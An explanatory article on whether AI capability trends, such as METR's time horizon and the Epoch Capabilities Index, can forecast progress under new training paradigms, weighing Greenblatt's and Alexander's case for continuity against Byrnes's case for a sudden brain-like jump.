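# Reliability of historical AI capability trends for forecasting new training paradigms

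## What capability trends measure and what a training paradigm is

Researchers track the progress of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by testing each new model and plotting its result against its release date. A capability trend is the change in these results over time. Some trends have been so regular that forecasters extend them to estimate, for example, when an AI system will be able to complete software projects that take a skilled person a month.

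Each point on a capability trend line comes from a model built with the methods of its time, and those methods change. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, mentions that industry insiders have hinted at a breakthrough in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from experience after its release. Forecasters disagree on whether the old trend would still be a sound baseline for systems that learn this way, and on whether their abilities would rise gradually or all at once.

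### What models learn from

A training paradigm is a basic way of giving an AI system its abilities, defined by what the system learns from and what signal it trains on.

Pretraining uses a very large body of mostly human writing. The model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label them. Pretraining is a kind of imitation learning, which means learning by copying recorded behaviour. The model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning because they all help to predict what people write.

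In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes attempts that scored well more likely. An RL environment is a task with automatic scoring on which a model can practise. A typical example is a programming exercise with hidden tests.

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and training makes the chains that end in a correct answer more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks where answers are harder to check.

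Pretraining was the main source of gains for most of the roughly five years before reasoning models appeared. Each major model trained on orders of magnitude more data than its predecessor, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts, and the improvement was so consistent that researchers wrote "scaling laws" for it. In late 2024, headlines began to report that the returns were shrinking, and GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. By then OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI reported using ten times as much RL compute (computation spent on RL) for o1's successor, o3, according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

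Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's published record shows pretraining almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, so almost all of the company's progress in between came from reasoning and other training after the pretraining stage. The flat stretch may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researcher Toby Ord also doubts the shape of the curve on measurement grounds. Still, it is fairly clear that pretraining led at first, reasoning training took over during 2024 and 2025, and both contributed in 2026.

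Every reasoning model starts out as a pretrained one, so reasoning training did not replace pretraining. How much ability reasoning training itself adds is disputed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that RL and other techniques draw them out. Redwood Research treats the question as open and warns that if RL only brings out what a pretrained model "already had", its gains might soon run out.

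### Three measures of ability

The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning, and METR later enlarged the set to 228. The researchers paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed the successful attempts, estimating the time for the rest. At the short end, picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds. At the long end, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

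p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with probability one half. β determines how quickly the success probability falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1, for instance, the model would complete a third of tasks that take twice its time horizon.

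METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour time horizon as a measure of task difficulty. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

The time horizon has grown so much that an ordinary chart is useless for it. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes. Plotted on an ordinary scale, all the early models would lie flat along the bottom. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so that the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. A quantity that doubles every T months gains the same height, log 2, in every period of T months:

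log h(m) = log h(0) + (m / T) · log 2

where m counts the months. That is the equation of a straight line. Steady doubling and a straight line on a logarithmic scale are the same thing, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to their data and got a doubling about every seven months; with the larger set of tasks, METR got a doubling about every 4.3 months for models released since 2023. A straight line does not imply that every doubling is equally hard to achieve, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

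The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses a different difficulty. Standard tests, or benchmarks, wear out: within months or a few years the best models score near 100%, and the test can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how to join many short-lived tests into one long scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

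score = σ(α · (C − D))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope α is how sharply the score changes with ability. The method finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce a table of known scores (1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks in the original paper). Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that have scores on benchmarks from both sets.

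The ECI's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. The calculation uses neither dates nor compute, so the roughly steady rise that Ho and colleagues found over time was not built into the index. The rise is also linear on an ordinary scale. When the index launched, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, so the ECI already behaves much like the logarithm of a time horizon.

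Log-perplexity applies to pretraining alone. Researchers keep some text out of the training data, run the model over it, and note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average error over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. No model can reach zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability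 that the model gave to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model. Small changes in the score accompany large changes in ability, and Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score.

He also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically improves ability without changing log-perplexity. A forecaster who tracked only log-perplexity would have seen almost no progress at OpenAI during the years when its models learned to reason.

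### Extending a line through time or through compute

A capability trend tracks ability over calendar time, but a forecaster can instead extend the relation between ability and the resources used in training. Those resources are usually measured as effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a third of the computation counts as a threefold gain. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that training computation would grow about 3.5-fold a year and that algorithms were improving about 4.5-fold a year, which together increase effective compute roughly 16-fold each year.

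Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how the two kinds of forecast connect. They write the time horizon Y as a function of effective compute, the product of the algorithmic multiplier A and training computation C. If that function is a power law, then

log Y = a + γ · (log A + log C)

where a and γ are constants. The time horizon then grows at a steady rate over the calendar only as long as effective compute does. Take γ as one half for the sake of an example. Effective compute that grows 16-fold a year raises the time horizon fourfold a year, a doubling every six months. Cut the growth of effective compute to fourfold a year, and the same curve gives a doubling every twelve months. The relation between compute and ability has held perfectly, and the calendar trend has broken.

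Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, Whitfill and colleagues expected a time horizon of one month in 2033, whereas extrapolating the trend by calendar date gives 2029. Their data end before the acceleration of 2026. They also assume that algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows, which rules out a surge in progress from AI systems doing the research.

The choice between the two lines matters even more for a new paradigm. The calendar trend reflects progress from every source, including unforeseen changes of method, so anyone who extends it assumes that such changes will continue at about the same rate. The relation between compute and ability is specific to one training method. A forecaster can try to include a new method in the algorithmic multiplier, but that multiplier is defined only if the old method could have reached the same performance with enough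 extra compute.

### Ways of leaving a trend

A trend break is a lasting departure from the earlier trend, and it can take several forms. As an illustration, a hypothetical measure stands at 1 today and doubles every 4 months.

| Months from today | Earlier line | One-off 4x gain | Doubling time falls to 2 months | New method starts at 1/16, doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1/16 |
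| 8 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 16 |
| 24 | 64 | 256 | 4,096 | 256 |

A one-off gain of 4x is a shift in level. It equals two doublings, which take 8 months on the earlier line, so the measure is now 8 months ahead. Because the slope has not changed, every later milestone also arrives 8 months early.

When the slope of a trend increases, the measure has no lead over the earlier trend at first, but the lead keeps growing. If the slope doubles, the measure is 8 months ahead of the earlier trend after 8 months and 16 months ahead after 16. A forecaster who mistakes a change of slope for a shift in level will be nearly right at first but badly wrong later.

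In a restart from below, a new method starts out worse than the established one but improves faster. In the table, it catches up at month 16. Many charts plot only the best model at each date, so the new method would not appear on them until then, when the line would seem to bend upwards. If its developers took the method from well below the line to well above it between two public releases, the chart would show a sudden jump instead.

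Such sudden gains are called jumps, or discontinuities, and are conventionally measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate they equal. For a measure that doubles steadily, the size is the number of doublings gained multiplied by the doubling time. The 4x gain equals 8 months of progress if the doubling time is 4 months and 14 months if it is 7, so the same gain is a bigger jump when the earlier trend was slower. For a measure that rises linearly, the size is the gain divided by the yearly rate. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about that size, so it equals about one year of progress.

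Forecasters disagree about how a new paradigm would affect capability trends. Some expect the trends to continue at about the established rate as new methods replace old ones, much as Redwood Research saw the time horizon rise smoothly through the shift to reasoning training. Others expect a jump, in which a new paradigm, once it works, delivers years of ordinary progress in a short time. Still others expect current methods to run out of gains, so that progress stalls until somebody finds a new paradigm.

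## The case that trends carry through a change of paradigm

The case for extending a capability trend through a new paradigm does not require today's methods to last. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes one version of this case in the organisation's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). The blogger Scott Alexander makes another in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026).

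### Advances that are already priced in

In 2025, some people claimed that AI ability would jump once companies had good RL environments. They argued that companies had greatly increased their RL compute but had trained on poor environments, because good ones were hard to get quickly. Greenblatt replied that better environments had already produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements were "priced in", meaning that the existing trend already reflected them.

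Greenblatt applies the same reasoning to AI progress in general. A straight-line trend is the combined result of many hard-won advances, several of which look large enough to the people who make them to push progress above the trend. But the trend already reflects a regular supply of such advances, and progress would have slowed without them. He would see it as a bad sign for future progress if companies had no promising ideas in hand.

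This argument is about what to expect on average, and it leaves room for surprises. Greenblatt advises giving each conspicuous advance some chance of pushing progress above the trend. He did this for the growth of RL at the start of 2025 and later thought he had been too optimistic.

### Converting an advance into time

Greenblatt estimates that a 4x gain in effective compute is worth about half a year of progress. The conversion is

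years of progress = log M / log G

where M is the factor by which the advance multiplies effective compute, and G is the factor by which effective compute grows in an ordinary year. Greenblatt's estimate of G is about 16. Two successive 4x gains make 16x, so each of them is worth half a year.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that every leading company regularly finds improvements, frequently worth about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and once in a while about 10x. The table converts these sizes into months. Training computation grows 3.5-fold a year in every column, and the columns differ only in how fast algorithms improve.

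| Size of the advance | Algorithms improve 3x a year | 4.5x a year (Greenblatt's guess) | 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 0.9 months | 0.8 months | 0.5 months |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 4x | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10x | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |

The 3x rate is Epoch AI's estimate for pretraining, which Redwood Research considers too low for practical work such as programming. The 16x rate is the lower end of the range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It probably overstates progress at the frontier, because it measures how quickly later models match an ability that earlier models already had. Greenblatt thinks that such catching up is easier, at least at first, than moving the frontier. The half-year figure could be off by a couple of months in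 either direction, but a 4x gain would still equal well under a year of progress.

### Four objections and Greenblatt's replies

**Companies may have neglected environments until recently.** If so, better environments could not have driven the earlier gains, and their benefit would be still to come. Greenblatt answers that the extra effort would have to come from other projects that were nearly as productive, so the net gain would be modest. Companies have been shifting effort between projects all along, and the trend already reflects this. His reply fails if environments are a far better use of resources than anything else. He grants that this is possible but sees little public evidence for it.

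He does expect companies to spend heavily on environments. OpenAI was spending perhaps $30 billion in 2025, and a company of that size could plausibly put $1 billion into environments, enough for 100,000 at $10,000 each. If the work relies mainly on human labour, it will take time to organise, and the gains will arrive gradually.

**AI systems may learn to build their own training environments.** Once they crossed some threshold of ability, their progress could become self-reinforcing. Greenblatt doubted that there is a sharp threshold, because a system that cannot build a good environment alone can already help engineers build a mediocre one. He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment. By that estimate, an AI system would have to succeed at day-long tasks at least 80% of the time, which he thought was perhaps three years away.

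Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its estimates of AI ability rose sharply within months. It puts the time horizon of public models between a month and several years on one favourable class of programming tasks, those that are easy to check and need no new ideas. It leaves open whether building an RL environment belongs in that class, since it is hard to tell whether an environment is sound.

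Greenblatt thinks companies make many mistakes in their training runs, but he doubts that eliminating them would bring more than about half a year of progress. He considers losses above 4x unlikely, since a company losing more than that could train at a quarter of the scale until it had fixed the problems. He also expects the mistakes to continue, because companies keep moving to larger computer clusters and get only a few attempts at each new scale.

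**OpenAI may have made a breakthrough in checking answers.** Its AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and this was rumoured to come from a new way of verifying written proofs. Greenblatt thought the advance was probably real but would bring less than three months' progress in programming. Programming tasks are often easy to check already, so a better checker helps less there than in written mathematics. Google DeepMind did about as well at the Olympiad, probably without the same technique.

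All four objections concern improvements to paradigms already in use, mostly reasoning training but also pretraining in the case of botched runs. They are therefore an easier test of the trends than a new paradigm would be. As evidence that trends also hold through a new paradigm, Greenblatt points to the smooth rise of the time horizon while companies adopted reasoning training, and to a similar pattern he sees in other industries, where the gains from different approaches tend to average out.

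### Where a new paradigm would start

Alexander argues that a new paradigm becomes useful to AI companies only once scaling the old one no longer improves results efficiently. Until then, companies do not need it and will not risk pursuing it. If scaling current methods stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. He then expects one of these to work and progress to resume from where it left off at the same rate. Extrapolating the present trend may therefore be the best forecast even if language models never reach human-level ability. Alexander also estimates, from the spacing of past discoveries, that the wait for a new paradigm could be short.

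The airspeed record shows how a trend can continue through changes in technology. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander describes the record as the product of three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The sequence stopped with ramjets at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

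Alexander's claim about where a new paradigm starts is better supported than his claim about how fast it improves. Companies have little reason to release a model that is worse than their existing ones, so the first models released under a new method will usually perform near the level the old method has reached. But the new method need not improve at the old method's rate. If the old method is still improving when the new one overtakes it, the new one must be improving faster at that moment. If the old method has stalled, the new one can overtake it at any speed.

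Amodei gives a reason to expect faster progress early in a new paradigm. He wrote in January 2025 that companies were spending so little on the RL stage of training that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and that they were racing to spend hundreds of millions. Alexander notes that scaling up took up most of the five years between the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the release of ChatGPT. He argues that the delay would be short for a company that found a new paradigm in 2030, because it would already have the computers. This also suggests that the new method could pass through its early growth very quickly.

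Reasoning training fits his account only in part. It arrived amid reports that the returns to pretraining were shrinking, as he would predict. But pretraining had not reached its limit, as its renewed gains in 2026 showed. Progress also sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, although the earliest data are very uncertain. Someone who had extended the old slope from April 2024 would have expected a gain that took about thirteen months to take two years.

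### How much one advance can contribute

A sum of many advances is steady only if no single advance makes up much of it. Suppose that advances arrive independently at random times. The variance of a year's progress is then

variance = λ₁ · s₁² + λ₂ · s₂² + …

where s is the size of one kind of advance, as a fraction of an average year's progress, and λ is the average number of that kind per year. Twenty advances a year, each worth 5%, give a variance of 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. The standard deviation is the square root of that, so a typical year differs from the average by about 22%.

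If one advance worth half a year's progress replaces ten of the small ones, the average stays the same, but the standard deviation rises to 52%. In more than a third of years no large advance arrives, and progress runs at about half its usual pace. Over ten years the differences partly cancel, and the total typically differs from its expected value by only 17%. A trend line can therefore stay fairly straight for a decade even when progress varies greatly from year to year. Real advances are not fully independent, though. As Greenblatt says, when one line of research disappoints, companies move people to another, and that steadies the total.

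Some advances in AI have been large by this standard. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 10x the pretraining compute to match reasoning models on science and mathematics tests, which is equal to ten months of progress at Greenblatt's rate. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 1x to 100x. It includes the benefit of letting the model think for longer when it answers, and the tests are of the kind that reasoning training helps most.

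Efficiency gains in pretraining were even more concentrated in a few innovations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than half. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, the researchers estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360x over the LSTM, the older network design that transformers displaced. The switch to transformers accounts for 352x of this. Another 3.7x comes from the "Chinchilla" rule, a better way of dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. Together the two make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

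A few small advances spread over the years could not have produced a steady trend on that scale, so its smoothness needs another explanation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. A single discovery from 2017 could therefore keep producing gains for years as companies trained larger models, and much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be steady growth in compute. This extrapolates a long way from networks with at most 29 million parameters, and it leaves out improvements in training data.

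Their experiments also support Greenblatt's point about insiders. Multiplying the gains they measured for each innovation separately predicts a combined gain of 21.7x, but using all the innovations together gave only 7.9x. Advances overlap, so each looks more valuable when tested alone.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* that, outside AI, most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He proposes testing whether progress in machine learning is unusually uneven by checking whether a few papers collect an unusually large share of the citations. He expected to find no such difference, but he did not present the data. One reader objected that small improvements need not add up smoothly. Each step towards the first nuclear bomb added nothing to the explosive yield until the pieces came together, when it went from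 zero to about 22 kilotons.

### The conditions for a steady trend

Greenblatt attaches a condition to his argument: companies can keep finding new advances because the effort they put into research has grown exponentially. A standard model from economics, which Whitfill and colleagues use, shows why the growth matters:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. As algorithms improve, A rises and lowers the growth rate, which represents good ideas becoming harder to find. The rate holds steady only if E rises fast enough to offset this. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth rate of E halves that of A. If E stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but each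 doubling of efficiency would take longer than the one before.

Compute probably cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long. In May 2025 Greenblatt expected the growth to slow by about 2029, as investment or chip-making capacity ran short, and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after that. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that slower compute growth delays harder milestones more. For AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time, OpenAI's projected spending implies a date seven years later than simple extrapolation.

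Greenblatt names other ways in which the trend could fail even if effort keeps growing:

- Advances could peter out by chance.
- A breakthrough could be so large that the trend does not absorb it. He counts perhaps two in about twenty years: deep learning at scale, which began with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and possibly the scaling of pretraining, which began with GPT-1.
- What looks like steady exponential growth could be the early part of a curve that flattens, or of one that keeps steepening.

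Research effort can also grow faster than before, and it seems to have done so in 2026. Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but by April he expected it to be faster. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* AI systems were by then doing some of the research that people had done under the old trend.

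## The case that a new paradigm would bring a sudden jump

Greenblatt and Alexander both expect a new paradigm to continue an existing trend. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a jump instead. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. He thinks this AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in two years at most, a very fast takeoff known in slang as "foom". He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

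### An undiscovered learning algorithm

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the cortex starts out more or less random and learns by one general method, which he considers the main source of human intelligence. The method must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, which is small. It must also be very general, because people invented farming, science and rockets with a brain design that has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

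Nobody knows how the cortex does this. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, some supported by toy simulations. Byrnes argues that a simulation of a correct and complete theory could do whatever a cortex can do. He concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm exists that AI researchers have not found.

He argues that language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that companies work around the gap with huge amounts of computation and labour. His example of what AI could not do in 2025 was to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, as people do without help from any other kind of being.

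Economists usually assume that people must do research to adapt AI to each new job, such as industrial design. Many forecasters who expect language models to keep improving assume that AI systems will do that research. Byrnes thinks the research will be unnecessary. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and a person can use it to learn industrial design or how to operate an unfamiliar robot. A brain-like AI might know nothing about cryptocurrency when first asked but understand it better than any expert after a day of study, so a benchmark run on the first day would badly underestimate its ability.

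### A thousand times less compute

Byrnes guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person would need about one consumer gaming GPU (graphics processor), both to run and to train from scratch. *Foom & Doom 1* puts the training requirement at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. The reference point is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train:

2 × 10²⁵ / 1,000 = 2 × 10²² operations

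In practice Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them would need about 23 days for the training run, close to the couple of weeks Byrnes expects. One reader of the post put the 2025 price of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000, and at that price the run would cost around $13,000. Byrnes infers that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

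At Greenblatt's rate of about 16x a year, a 1,000x gain equals about two and a half years of progress (log 1,000 / log 16). That figure applies to a method that matches GPT-4 with a thousandth of the compute. But Byrnes expects the successor to do things that language models could not do with any amount of compute. The multiplier is undefined for those abilities, so no number of years of language-model progress would equal the jump.

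This is why he considers today's curves of compute against performance irrelevant. Each learning method has its own curve, and he expects a brain-like algorithm to differ from LSTMs and transformers far more than they differ from each other. He gives the same answer to people who say that a successor would be "just" another kind of machine learning. Machine learning methods can differ enormously, and he expects this one to be far more capable with far less compute, and much harder to make safe.

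### Thirty person-years of research

Byrnes agrees with Alexander that a new method will struggle to attract money or attention until it does something that language models cannot, but they disagree about what follows. Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the same gap at millions of person-years, more than 30,000 times his upper estimate.

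Byrnes argues that language models became useful early because they imitate human text, which already contains so much human ability, but he thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. Brains do not learn mainly by copying. Children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created their own sign language, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing it. Byrnes compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. He thinks any obstacle that could keep a brain-like AI from superintelligence would already have kept it from using language and doing useful intellectual work.

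Greenblatt, replying to the post, doubts this, partly because developers could mix imitation into the new method to get weaker versions first. Byrnes challenges people who expect a gradual rise to name a bottleneck that would let a system do impressive work yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think of one. Greenblatt suggests the algorithm itself. He points out that much of a modern language model also has a simple core that a 30-page guide could explain, yet reaching it took many years of research.

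In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, Byrnes concludes that language models mostly did not get their gains from thousands of small algorithmic discoveries. If they had, a successor would probably need a long series of its own. Drawing largely on measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, he estimates that better core algorithms have contributed probably less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the transformer itself and the right settings for training it. He thinks much of the rest of what people call algorithmic progress came from better data and from tuning for particular hardware.

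He checked this against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. His rough breakdown of the 600x difference is

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (better data)

The factors are guesses he fitted to the total, and he says he has no experience training language models. Even by his figures, better data contributed the most, and good data takes a lot of human work. He answers that a brain-like AI would not draw its abilities from training data, and would need so little compute that researchers could test ideas much faster. Both answers assume disputed properties of the successor.

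### A jump without self-improvement

Many forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes explains why his does not with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Forecasters who start from language models assume that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving AI, is high and rising, but that research effort rises faster because AI systems join in. They need AI's help because fitting a million person-years of research into one year takes the labour of a million researchers, which only AI could supply. Byrnes instead bases his case for a fast takeoff on low recalcitrance, arguing that a small team could do the 30 person-years of work required without AI's help. He accepts that self-improvement could shorten the last stretch, but thinks the AI would already have the general competence that matters by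 then.

*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that zero to two years would separate "seemingly irrelevant" AI from superintelligence. At the low end, a system would go from one to the other during a single training run, perhaps within a week. Byrnes expects that nobody would release the system before then, because cheap training would remove the pressure to earn revenue and engineers would gain more from improving the current version than from selling it. A chart of public models would then include no systems from the new paradigm until after the jump.

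### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, someone would surely have found it already. Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he lists some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcases and baseball bats are weak parallels, because no research field was spending billions of dollars on either.

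His better parallel was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. When he wrote, no one had proved it, despite a $1 million prize. He suggested that it might simply be hard to prove, and that a proof might still seem elegant in hindsight. He left open whether a decade of spending on the scale of AI research would have solved it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Specialists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, certified it the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks. Alpöge directed the search, and Claude far surpassed him in the final stages.

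The proof supports part of the analogy. It shows that able people can fail for 167 years to solve a problem that has a solution, so a long failure to find a brain-like algorithm is weak evidence that none exists. But the proof does not yet support the idea that such solutions are simple. It runs to about 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge does not understand all of its arguments. However, computer-checked proofs are far longer than proofs written for people, and a much shorter one may appear.

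Byrnes's doubts about the power of money look weaker now. AI companies spent billions on general-purpose models, and one of those models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis 17 months after his post. The Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first announced a proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating still found the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking than the weaker one.

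### Language models as discoverers and competitors

The Riemann proof is also relevant to another objection. Many forecasters expect AI systems to discover the next paradigm, which would make it a product of AI research already under way. Byrnes disagreed in 2025 because he expected language models to help only as much as earlier research tools such as Google and the programming library PyTorch.

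That comparison no longer fits mathematics. But no program can check a new learning algorithm step by step as Lean checks a proof, so researchers have to train a system and see what it can do. Still, if Byrnes is right about compute, each test would take little of it, and AI agents could run thousands of them. So his own estimate makes discovery by AI more likely.

He adds that he hardly minds who discovers the new paradigm, because the dangers he works on begin afterwards. But it matters a lot for forecasting, because language models that could make the discovery would already be strong researchers. The jump would then start from a higher point on the trend and might be smaller.

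Other critics think that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival paradigm matters. In a 2025 post, Byrnes replied that they never would, whatever companies added to them. He did not argue for this claim there, and he acknowledged that he could be wrong. He gave part of his reasoning in July 2026, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. He estimates that reinforcement learning may supply only 0.01% of the information that a model absorbs, even if it takes half of all training compute. Models still reason in fairly readable language, although the rewards in reasoning training generally do not depend on readability. AlphaZero, by contrast, overtook centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours.

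If he is right, the smooth rise of the time horizon through the arrival of reasoning training is weak evidence about a real change of paradigm, because the main source of ability hardly changed. But the amount of information may be the wrong thing to measure. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, pretraining raises a model's chance of completing a task from practically nothing to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from 0.1% to 90%. The first step takes 322 bits of selection and the second about 10, yet only the second makes the model useful and shows up in capability trends, which record completed tasks.

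He also wrote that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models cannot, "not now and not ever". He admitted that he finds it hard to turn this into predictions of what future models will fail to do. He is confident that they could not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but they might do a great deal short of that without proving him wrong. He said that mathematicians who study AI-generated results can quickly understand them with concepts they already have. This is harder to judge for the Riemann proof, because mathematicians are still working out shorter explanations of it, and it will be unclear how many of its ideas are new until they finish.

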